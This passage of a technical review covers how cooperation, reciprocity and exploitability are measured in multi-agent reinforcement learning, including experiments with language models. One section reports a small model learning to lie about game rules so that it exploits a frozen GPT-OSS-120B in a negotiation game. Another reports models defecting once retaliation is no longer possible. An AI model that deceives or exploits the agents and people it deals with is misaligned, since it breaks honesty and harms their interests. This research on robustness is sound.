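Training one agent alone is the simplest test of ability. If a lone agent strips the map in Harvest, competition can't be the cause, and a group's failure with the same learning method is weak evidence about the dilemma. If the lone agent harvests sustainably, as it did for Perolat and colleagues, the method can learn restraint. The test can't show whether agents can hunt together or hit a rival, because these skills require another player.

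Researchers can instead reward the missing behaviour within a group. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained Harvest agents on rewards from a model that had learned which episodes scored better on group measures such as sustainability. The agents learned to hold back when apples were scarce, so agents can learn restraint in a group too. But this reward gives agents both a different goal and more frequent feedback on their progress towards it, so their success doesn't show that they could have learned restraint from the reward for apples alone.

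Another test automates one part of the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a language model tasks that required information held by the other copies. Sharing carried no penalty, and the researchers told the agents to maximise the group's revenue, so there was no social dilemma. In one condition, a program sent all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, a program answered every request and the agents had to ask for information and submit the finished tasks.

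OpenAI's o3 reached 15% of the best possible output when the test depended on its willingness to share, and 95% when it depended on its ability to do the rest of the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 86% on the first test and 26% on the second. The same method could be used in Gathering by adding an action that aims and fires automatically. If agents with small networks then attacked as often as agents with large ones, they had probably attacked less before because aiming was hard to learn.

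Automating part of a task can also make the rest harder. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached 50% of the best output, but its output fell to 17% of the best when the program sent the requests. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as withholding. The model may instead have struggled with the number of requests, since the program asked every holder for every missing piece.

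### Changing the start and the length of training

If agents have the necessary skill, an analyst can start them with the other behaviour and continue training under the original rewards. For example, agents that learned to be peaceful in Gathering could be restarted as skilled attackers. If they keep attacking and get more reward than before, the earlier runs missed a better policy. If they stop, attacking probably doesn't increase their reward against those partners. Starting small networks as attackers would also show whether they can carry out attacks they rarely discover on their own.

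A curriculum is another way to change the starting point, but it can introduce its own bias. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), language models began with very short Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which defection was rational, and then remained pessimistic in later games where cooperation could work. According to the paper, the results don't show whether curricula are unreliable in general or this one was badly designed. An analyst should therefore try more than one curriculum and check whether the behaviour lasts through further training in the final game.

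The answer can also depend on how long the agents train. An analyst who had ended training before Perolat and colleagues' agents started firing the beam would have called them peaceful. Firing had become more worthwhile by the time they started, so the delay doesn't prove that they were slow to learn. Training new agents against frozen partners from each phase would show whether slow learning or changing incentives caused the delay.

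If agents still don't find a better policy, the search may have been too weak. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a Stag Hunt matrix game that requires no skill. Two hunters get 4 each, a lone forager gets 3, two foragers get 1 each, and a lone hunter can lose as much as 100. With that loss, hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts more than about 99% of the time.

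Each player starts with a random probability of hunting and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its own payoff. If both start below the threshold $q$, both drift towards foraging. The chance of reaching joint hunting is therefore at most

$$1 - q^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{101}{102}\right)^2 \approx 2\%$$

Five independent runs would all miss the better equilibrium at least 90% of the time.

Tang and colleagues search more widely by training agents under randomly altered payoffs, testing the policies in the original game, and continuing to train the best ones there. For the Stag Hunt matrix, they prove that $k$ such runs find joint hunting with probability at least $1 - 0.6^k$, which is over 99% for ten runs. Yasir and colleagues' curriculum produced hunters by changing the rewards in a similar way.

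This guarantee doesn't extend to Markov games, where a search can fail any number of times even when a better policy exists. Researchers can get some idea of how strong a search is by first trying it on a version of the game with a known better policy. If the search misses that policy, its failure to find one in the original game is weak evidence about the agents' incentives.

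## Does an agent's cooperation depend on its partner's conduct?

Two agents that leave each other's coins alone for a whole episode of the Coin Game could be cooperating unconditionally or reciprocally. An *unconditional* cooperator would leave its partner's coins alone whatever the partner did, while a *reciprocal* cooperator would start taking them if the partner took its coins. When two cooperators meet, neither ever defects, so the two kinds behave identically and earn the same rewards. But they give a selfish partner different incentives, because it gains by taking an unconditional cooperator's coins and can end up worse off if it takes a reciprocal cooperator's.

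### Pairing the agent with fixed partners

To test whether an agent's cooperation depends on its partner's conduct, an analyst can freeze the agent's policy and pair it first with a partner that always cooperates, then with one that always defects. In a Markov game, these partners are usually trained policies already labelled as cooperative or defecting. A reciprocal agent should cooperate with the first partner and defect against the second. The analyst also needs both players' payoffs, because an agent may retaliate too weakly to make any difference.

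Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define two measures for this purpose. Let player 1 use the frozen policy $X$, and let $V_i$ now stand for player $i$'s average total reward. Then

$$\text{Incentive}(X) = V_2^{(X,\pi^C)} - V_2^{(X,\pi^D)} \qquad \text{Safety}(X) = V_1^{(X,\pi^D)} - V_1^{(\pi^D,\pi^D)}$$

Incentive is how much better the partner does by cooperating than by defecting. Safety is what the agent gets against a defector minus what it would get by defecting too, so a large negative value means the agent is easy to exploit. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat has an incentive of 30 − 13 = 17 and a safety of 9 − 10 = −1.

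For an unconditional cooperator, incentive equals R − T and safety equals S − P, which are the negatives of greed and fear respectively. In any game with greed, the partner of an unconditional cooperator therefore earns more by defecting than by cooperating.

*Best Response Shaping* (2024), which trains agents for the Coin Game, uses a simpler version of the test. It reports that an agent that never retaliates averages a return of −0.31 against a partner that always defects. The paper's own agents averaged −0.11 and those of an earlier method averaged −0.03, so both retaliated. These returns measure how well an agent protects itself, but not whether its partner would have done better by cooperating.

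An agent can behave differently in the two pairings without being reciprocal. In the Coin Game, a defector takes coins that the agent would otherwise have reached, so the agent's own counts change even if its policy ignores the partner's conduct. A stricter test is to let the agent play with each partner for a while, then reset both games to the same board position and continue without changing partners. If the agent's first actions after the reset still differ, the difference must come from its memory.

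An agent can also respond to its partner without being reciprocal. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against partners with randomly chosen strategies. The agents learned to identify each partner from its moves and switch to a best response within the episode. Defection is the best response to both a constant cooperator and a constant defector. A perfect best responder would therefore look like an unconditional defector in the two-partner test, although it would cooperate with tit-for-tat for most of a long game.

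Pairing an agent with a reciprocal partner shows whether its cooperation depends on the partner's conduct. The Melting Pot suite includes partners for its version of the Coin Game, among them a constant cooperator, a constant defector and several that punish. Agapiou and colleagues describe one punisher that, after the agent takes a single coin of the punisher's colour, collects coins of both colours for the next 100 steps.

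### Four probabilities in a repeated matrix game

In a repeated matrix game, the analyst can look at how the agent responds to each possible outcome of the previous round. Write CD for a round in which the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and $p_{CD}$ for the probability that the agent cooperates in the next round. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes the standard strategies in this way:

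| Strategy | $p_{CC}$ | $p_{CD}$ | $p_{DC}$ | $p_{DD}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | $x$ | 1 | $x$ |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the tit-for-tat row, the probability depends only on the partner's last action. The generous version also forgives a defection with probability $x$.

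The analyst estimates each probability by counting. If CD occurs 20 times and the agent cooperates in the next round after three of them, $p_{CD}$ is about 0.15. Two steady cooperators produce only CC, so their play can't be used to estimate the other three probabilities. Pairing the agent with a partner that acts at random helps to produce the missing outcomes. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) tested language models against random partners that defected 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, as well as against constant cooperators and defectors.

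An agent's probability of cooperating on the first move needs to be estimated separately from its four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. *Best Response Shaping* describes a variant of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. It has the same four probabilities as ordinary tit-for-tat, but two copies of it always defect against each other.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, break the four probabilities down into three contrasts. With each scaled to lie between −1 and 1, they are:

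$$\text{Reciprocity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{CC} + p_{DC} - p_{CD} - p_{DD}\right)$$

$$\text{Persistence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{CC} + p_{CD} - p_{DC} - p_{DD}\right)$$

$$\text{Matching} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{CC} + p_{DD} - p_{CD} - p_{DC}\right)$$

Reciprocity measures how much the partner's last action affects whether the agent cooperates, and persistence measures how much the agent's own last action does. Matching measures how much more often the agent cooperates after both players made the same choice than after they made different ones. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two measures, while win-stay, lose-shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the other two. Han and colleagues warn against using $p_{CD} - p_{DC}$ to measure reciprocity, because it equals persistence minus reciprocity.

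A more common index has a similar flaw. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models, takes an agent's cooperation rate after its partner cooperates and subtracts its rate after the partner defects. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and repeats its own last action 90% of the time. If 100 previous rounds consist of 45 CC, 45 DD, five CD and five DC, the agent cooperates after 82% of its partner's cooperative moves and 18% of its defections. The index is 0.64, although the agent does not reciprocate at all. The index is misleading because the two players usually chose the same action in the previous round. Against a partner that chooses at random, the players' previous actions are unrelated and the problem disappears.

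Han and colleagues applied their contrasts to five language models, each playing a copy of itself, in 10,000 ten-round games in total. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in every model, so the models' own previous moves mattered more than their partners', which a cooperation rate alone would not have shown. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen3 235B.

Ten rounds are too few to identify a strategy, however. Han and colleagues labelled each player's moves with the closest standard strategy, but about 95% of the sequences labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly match any standard strategy. In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had people play for 100 rounds and concluded that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture learning. The same concern applies to a frozen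 agent with memory, because it can still adapt during an episode.

Cooperation can also depend on what the partner is still able to do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models on games that included a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Averaging over all ten rounds would hide this difference.

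### What can the agent remember?

The design of an agent's network can show, without any test, that its cooperation cannot be reciprocal. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a policy can reward past cooperation only if it has access to some record of it. A single frame of the Coin Game shows where the players and the current coin are, but not who took the last one. An agent that sees only this frame and has no memory may have learned to cooperate, but its action probabilities for a given frame are the same whether its partner has stolen every coin so far or none.

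In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players without memory can sustain only mutual defection, but one bit of memory that records the partner's last move can be enough to sustain cooperation between patient players.

Leibo and colleagues' agents lacked memory, so peace between them in Gathering could not have depended on remembering earlier attacks. But the current frame sometimes contains traces of past conduct. A filthy river in Cleanup shows that players haven't cleaned enough, and a bare patch in Harvest shows that somebody picked too much. A memoryless agent can respond to these traces, but they don't show who was responsible, so its response may hurt players who cooperated.

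Memory makes reciprocity possible but doesn't ensure that agents learn it. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents that could see both players' last actions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another, and play started as if both had just cooperated. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but cooperation emerged reliably only when the researchers removed the dilemma by lowering the temptation payoff until cooperating was the better choice in every round.

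### A benchmark for reciprocity

A score for incentive or safety is easier to interpret beside that of an agent built to be reciprocal. Lerer and Peysakhovich constructed one, called *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* or amTFT. It works as follows:

1. Before the game, train a cooperative policy for each player on the sum of both players' rewards, and a defecting policy for each on its own reward.
2. Start with the cooperative policy. After each action by the partner, estimate how much the partner gained by departing from its own cooperative policy. This gain is the *debit*.
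3. Add the debits together. If the total passes a threshold, switch to the defecting policy for $k$ steps, then reset the total to zero and cooperate again.

Let $Q_2^{CC}(s,a)$ be the partner's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and both players cooperate from then on. The debit for action $a_t$ is

$$d_t = Q_2^{CC}(s_t, a_t) - Q_2^{CC}\bigl(s_t, \pi_2^C(s_t)\bigr)$$

In the experiments, amTFT estimated the debit by simulation. It ran several copies of the game in which the partner started with the action it had actually taken, and several in which the partner started with the cooperative action. Both players then followed their cooperative policies. The debit was the difference in the partner's average reward between the two sets.

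The punishment has to cost the partner more than it gained. Let $D_kC$ mean that both players defect for $k$ steps and then cooperate. For a debit of $d$, amTFT chooses $k$ so that, from the next state $s'$,

$$V_2^{CC}(s') - V_2^{D_kC}(s') > \alpha d, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The main text of the paper prints the left-hand side with its sign reversed, but the proof gives it as written here. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, a partner who defects against a cooperator gains 1 compared with mutual cooperation, and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. With $\alpha = 3$ and no discounting, two rounds of punishment are enough.

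Raising the threshold makes an estimation error less likely to trigger punishment by amTFT, but lets the partner defect more before it is punished. Raising $\alpha$ lowers the partner's payoff from defecting, but also increases the damage when amTFT punishes by mistake.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner who knows everything about an amTFT agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. If the game starts in the cooperative phase, both then cooperate forever. The proof uses a version without estimation error that punishes any positive debit, and it needs these conditions:

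- Any cooperative policy for one player works equally well with any cooperative policy for the other, and they always divide the total reward in the same way.
- During a punishment, the partner can do no better than follow its own defecting policy until the punishment ends.
- In every state, $V_2^{CC}(s) - V_2^{DD}(s) > d^*/\gamma$, where $d^*$ is the most the partner can ever gain from a single departure and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

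The last condition ensures that the partner has enough future reward to lose. The division by $\gamma$ is there because the punishment starts one step after the offence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation is worth 2 more per round than mutual defection, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma > \frac{1}{3}$$

Ordinary tit-for-tat is a best response to itself under nearly the same condition, $\gamma \ge 1/3$. Against tit-for-tat, a second tit-for-tat player earns exactly as much as a constant cooperator, so both are best responses if the players are patient enough. This contradicts Lerer and Peysakhovich's passing remark that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium because the best response is to cooperate always.

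The condition fails near the end of an episode of known length, when too little future reward remains. The theorem also doesn't limit amTFT's losses against a partner that keeps defecting. After each punishment, amTFT cooperates again even if its partner defected throughout. With two-round punishments, a constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma exploits amTFT every third round, but exploits tit-for-tat only in the first round.

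### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins, their version of the Coin Game on a 5 × 5 grid, and in a modified Atari Pong. In Pong, a player who scored gained 1 and the opponent lost 2, so their combined reward was highest when neither scored. Agents trained on the summed reward learned to hit the ball gently back and forth, while selfish agents tried to score.

The comparison also included a "grim" agent, which switches permanently to defection the first time its partner's action differs from the one its cooperative policy specifies. The table gives averages over 1,000 games for each pairing. "With itself" is the average reward when both players use the same kind of policy.

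| Policy | Coins: with itself | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: with itself | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Defecting | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, a partner of the cooperative policy scored 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. A partner of amTFT scored 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. Against a defector, amTFT lost much less than the cooperative policy, and two amTFT agents scored nearly as much as two cooperators.

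The grim agent was designed to reciprocate, but it scored almost the same as an agent that always defects. Two cooperative policies from separate training runs can take different routes to the same coin, and grim treats this harmless difference as a defection and never cooperates again. If both routes are equally good for the partner, amTFT's debit is zero on average, so it keeps cooperating. An analyst who judges conduct by comparing actions will make the same mistake as grim, so a payoff-based measure is more robust when there are many ways to cooperate.

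The Pong results for amTFT are less certain. The full payoff table in the paper's appendix implies a safety of −4 and an incentive of 0, which differ from the values above by more than rounding can explain. A later paper that used the same trained policies reported −5.2 and 2.6. So amTFT probably loses more to a defector in Pong than the table above shows, and gives its partner only a small reason to cooperate.

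Later work has compared agents with amTFT and adapted its design. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) trained agents to match how well others behaved, but in Coins these agents fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. The paper suggests that amTFT benefits from having purely cooperative and purely defecting policies in advance. The agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* can't see its partner's rewards, so it adds up its own losses from the partner's actions instead of the partner's gains.

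### When the partner is out of sight

amTFT has to observe its partner's actions to compute a debit. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposes an alternative, CCC, that uses only the agent's own rewards. In Fishery, one of the paper's games, two agents are on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so a cooperator leaves young fish for its partner.

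A CCC agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and defects otherwise. Let $\rho_{CC}$ be its long-run average reward when both cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$ its average when it cooperates with a defector. The threshold is

$$T_{\text{CCC}} = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Here a higher $\alpha$ makes the agent more lenient. The running average is all the memory the agent needs.

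Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner ends up with no more than it would from mutual defection. The main condition is that every pair of policies leads to a stable average reward that does not depend on the starting state. A game may not meet this condition if one early mistake, such as stripping a patch bare in Harvest, can ruin the rest of the episode.

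For games of limited length, the agent simulates many episodes with a cooperative partner and many with a defecting one, then calculates a separate threshold for each step. It uses a low percentile of the cooperative results instead of their average, so that ordinary bad luck doesn't trigger retaliation. In Fishery, CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

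The two methods did about equally well in Pong, but not in a risky version where each point cost the opponent 20 with probability 0.1 instead of 2 every time:

| Policy | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive | Risky Pong: safety | Risky Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| CCC | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

A point does the same average damage in both versions, but in risky Pong there is a 59% chance that a defector's first five points do none. CCC retaliates only after its rewards have fallen, which was often too late in games of 1,000 steps. The added risk made little difference to amTFT because it responds to an action's expected consequences.

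A CCC agent's cooperation depends on the rewards it receives, not directly on its partner's conduct. It may therefore punish a cooperative partner after a run of bad luck, and a partner that has defected can regain its cooperation by giving it extra reward. In ordinary Pong, tests with a fixed cooperator and a fixed defector would not distinguish a CCC agent from an amTFT agent. An analyst could tell them apart by keeping the partner's behaviour the same and changing only the agent's rewards, for example by removing some of the mature fish on the agent's side of the lake.

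## Can a selfish partner exploit the cooperation?

A selfish partner may always defect, but it may also defect just rarely enough to avoid retaliation, or exploit a weakness that no analyst thought to look for. Analysts search for these less obvious strategies by training an exploiter.

### Training an exploiter

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent's policy. An agent with memory can still respond to events within an episode, but it no longer learns from one episode to the next.
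2. Put a new agent in the partner's place and train it on its own reward alone.
3. Track both players' returns during training, and measure them again on fresh episodes at the end.
4. Compare both returns with what each player gets from mutual cooperation and from mutual defection.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained exploiters this way for zero-sum games, where one number is enough because the exploiter gains exactly what its victim loses. In a social dilemma, the two amounts can differ greatly. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* reports both returns when an agent that always uses its cooperative policy plays with a selfish partner that learns by PPO. The table shows average rewards per round in repeated matrix games.

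| Game | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection | Cooperative agent | Selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 10 | 2 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The selfish learner exploited the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It gained 0.7 compared with mutual cooperation, while the agent lost 2.3 and ended up below the mutual defection payoff.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both players receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The cooperative agent earned 5.1 less than under mutual cooperation, but the selfish learner also earned 1.5 less. An analyst who saw only the agent's return would conclude that its partner had profited at its expense, and the partner's return alone might not reveal any problem.

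### When the exploiter fails

As with regret, a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about a neural network trained against an agent that plays Liar's Poker.

Timbers and colleagues measured how much a search for weaknesses can miss. They tested their learned exploiter on simple poker players whose true weaknesses they could calculate, and compared it with a search method designed for poker.

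| Frozen player | Share of weakness found by learned exploiter | Share found by poker search |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither method was better against all three players. The learned exploiter alone would have missed nearly a third of the weakness of a player that always calls. The choice of exploiter can also change which agent looks safer. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports that, when the exploiters had little data to learn from, two agents trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than one trained to imitate human games. The ranking was less clear with the best exploiters found for each agent.

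In the Coin Game, a spatial social dilemma, a training method called POLA produces agents that reciprocate, and earlier work had described them as non-exploitable. *Best Response Shaping* tested them against Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game before each move. The search earned more against POLA agents than it would have by cooperating fully. The paper attributes this to POLA's training, which accounts only for partners that take a few learning steps. A partner that optimises for longer can find weaknesses that this training never exposed.

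A paper that reports a failed exploiter should therefore describe several attempts, with different algorithms, random seeds and training budgets. It should also show that the same exploiters succeed against an agent with a known weakness, such as an unconditional cooperator in a game with greed.

When an exploiter succeeds, the amount of training it needed also indicates how hard the weakness was to find. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess programs, a strong one that loses to one clever line of play and one that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, but the first program's weakness is much harder to find.

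### Trust-and-Split

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran exploiter tests on language models. Their game, Trust-and-Split, is a repeated negotiation over ten coins. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Each player privately receives a hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each coin at 1.
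2. Each player sends one message.
3. Both players propose at the same time how many coins they should get. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.
4. The game reveals both hands and both proposals, so a player can respond to a lie or a greedy claim in the next round.

The players do best together if they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more. The rules imply the following average payoffs per round, if each player has the winning hand half the time:

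| Behaviour | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and give the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
| Both always claim ten coins | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| First is honest and generous, second always claims ten | 25 | 52.5 |
| Second also convinces the first that it always has the losing hand | 0 | 55 |

The first three rows form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed and fear both equal to 2.5. In the last row, a perfect liar gains only 5 points over mutual cooperation by exploiting its partner, which loses all 50.

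Piche and colleagues first trained small language models against copies of themselves, with each copy learning from its own reward. The models reported their hands honestly but always claimed all the coins, so they received the mutual defection payoff.

The researchers then froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained a much smaller model against it. With all three random seeds, the small model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps. To claim the more valuable role in one exchange, the small model misstated which hand beats which. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and the division of coins that came with it. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying.

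In a similar run against GPT-5 nano, the exploiter, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), pulled ahead after about 150 steps. Its reward kept rising while GPT-5 nano's fell. This run used a single seed because of its cost. Both frozen models were set to low reasoning effort, and more careful reasoning might have caught a lie about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. The experiments show that a small model can find such a weakness by trial and error, but they do not show how common the weakness is among newer models.

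### Training an agent that its exploiter cooperates with

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. The *advantage* of an action is how much more return it brings than the player would expect on average from the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the partner. If $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the agent's and the partner's advantages at step $t$, the agent learns from

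$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t$$

The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose an action lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the sum is 2, the action's adjusted value is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = 2$, so training makes it more likely. If the sum is −2, the value is −4, and training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns to help its partner when things have gone well and to withhold help when they have gone badly.

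Duque and colleagues derive the extra term by assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own return and prefers actions it expects to give a higher return. Such a partner will change its behaviour if the agent changes which actions give higher returns.

In Trust-and-Split, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with cooperators, and almost always defected against defectors. Trust-and-Split then froze these agents and trained exploiters against them with the same selfish learning rule as before. With eight seeds, the exploiters learned to cooperate.

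A selfish partner does better to cooperate because it would lose more from retaliation than it gains by exploiting the agent. If the exploiter claims ten coins when it has the losing hand, it gets five coins worth 1 each, a gain of 5. If the agent retaliates by claiming ten coins in the next round, the exploiter loses 50 whenever it has the winning hand, or 25 on average. Partners of the frozen GPT-OSS-120B had no such incentive to cooperate.

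A perfect exploiter that knows which round is last could still do slightly better by claiming every coin in that round, as in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. This gains 2.5 points on average over ten rounds, out of a total of about 500. A training curve would hardly show such a small difference, so the result is better evidence against large weaknesses than against small ones.

Advantage Alignment doesn't reliably produce reciprocal agents either. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended with agents that earned the mutual defection payoff. A constant defector can't be exploited, but it doesn't cooperate either, so a paper should report how much the frozen agent cooperates alongside the exploiter test result. With $\beta = 0$, training produced no cooperation, and when $\beta$ was too high, agents could increase the extra term by making choices that were bad for themselves.

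### Extorting an agent that adapts

An agent that resists a constant defector can still be exploitable because it adapts to its partner. The partner can use *extortion*, making cooperation the agent's best option while keeping a larger share of the benefits. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012. In their exact version, the extorter's long-run gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the agent's gain.

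Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, S = −1 and T = 2. Suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. Against a partner that always cooperates, the long-run average payoffs per round are

$$\text{Extorter: } \tfrac{5}{7}(1) + \tfrac{2}{7}(2) = \tfrac{9}{7} \qquad \text{Partner: } \tfrac{5}{7}(1) + \tfrac{2}{7}(-1) = \tfrac{3}{7}$$

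The extorter gets three times as much as its partner. But the partner still does better by accepting these terms than by always defecting, which would leave it with 0 in the long run.

Weis and colleagues studied extortion among learning agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, repeated for 100 rounds. Their main results come from Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which an agent learns to predict the course of a game and uses the predictions to choose its actions. They ran a sequence of experiments, each with ten random seeds.

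First, they trained the agent described earlier, which identifies its partner from the partner's moves and adapts within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each episode, and the new agent learned to use this to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unequal terms.

The researchers then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both moved towards cooperation. Each tried to make the other cooperate more, which affected how they adapted within an episode and what they learned over many episodes. This result depends on their continued adaptation, because two copies of the fixed extorter above would eventually both defect in the same round and never cooperate again.

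In the last experiment, agents played half of their episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, from the beginning of training. They learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when they were given their partner's identity at the start and so did not need to infer it.

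The second experiment also shows how much an exploiter test can depend on the algorithm. The PPI extorter averaged about 0.9 per round, far above the payoff from mutual defection (0) but slightly below the payoff from mutual cooperation (1). When Weis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a standard method called advantage actor-critic (A2C), the extorter averaged about 1.25, so its victim can have averaged at most 0.5 with these payoffs. Compared with mutual cooperation, only the A2C extorter gained from its partner's weakness.

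Each extorter faced a frozen agent trained with the same method as the extorter, so the difference could mean that A2C finds better exploiters or that PPI produces agents that are harder to exploit. Training each kind of exploiter against both kinds of frozen agent would separate these explanations. A2C was also less reliable in the final step towards cooperation, because some pairs of extorters later returned to mutual defection.

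These experiments suggest how cooperation can emerge, but they don't show that the resulting cooperators resist exploitation. Weis and colleagues did not freeze the agents from the last experiment and train new exploiters against them.

### Why cooperating with a stranger carries some risk

Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, argue that no policy can combine complete safety with full cooperation towards unknown partners. Let $v_i$ be the most that player $i$ can guarantee itself whatever the others do. A policy $\pi_i$ is *$\epsilon$-safe* if its expected return is never more than $\epsilon$ below this value:

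$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})} \ge v_i - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_{-i}$$

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself at least P in every round by defecting. If it instead cooperates in the first round with probability $\alpha$ and its partner always defects, it loses $\alpha(P-S)$ on average. A perfectly safe player must therefore start by defecting. If its partner is also waiting for a sign of cooperation, neither will ever cooperate.

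The argument requires that defection is safe, that mutual cooperation is best for the group, and that the game involves fear of exploitation. In games without this fear, such as Chicken and some versions of Cleanup, cooperating is already the safest choice.

Where fear does exist, a small risk can be enough to start cooperation. Roman and colleagues treat $\epsilon$ as a budget, which they call *risk capital*. The player cooperates with a small probability at first. If its partner responds by cooperating, the player earns more than its guaranteed value and adds the surplus to the budget. It can then cooperate more often while risking only the original $\epsilon$ and its winnings.

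To calculate how fast cooperation can grow, they assume that the player's expected surplus in each round is proportional to its probability of cooperating in the round before, with a constant $d$. With $C = d/(P-S)$, the highest safe probability of cooperating in round $k$ satisfies

$$\alpha_k \le \alpha_{k-1} + C\,\alpha_{k-2}$$

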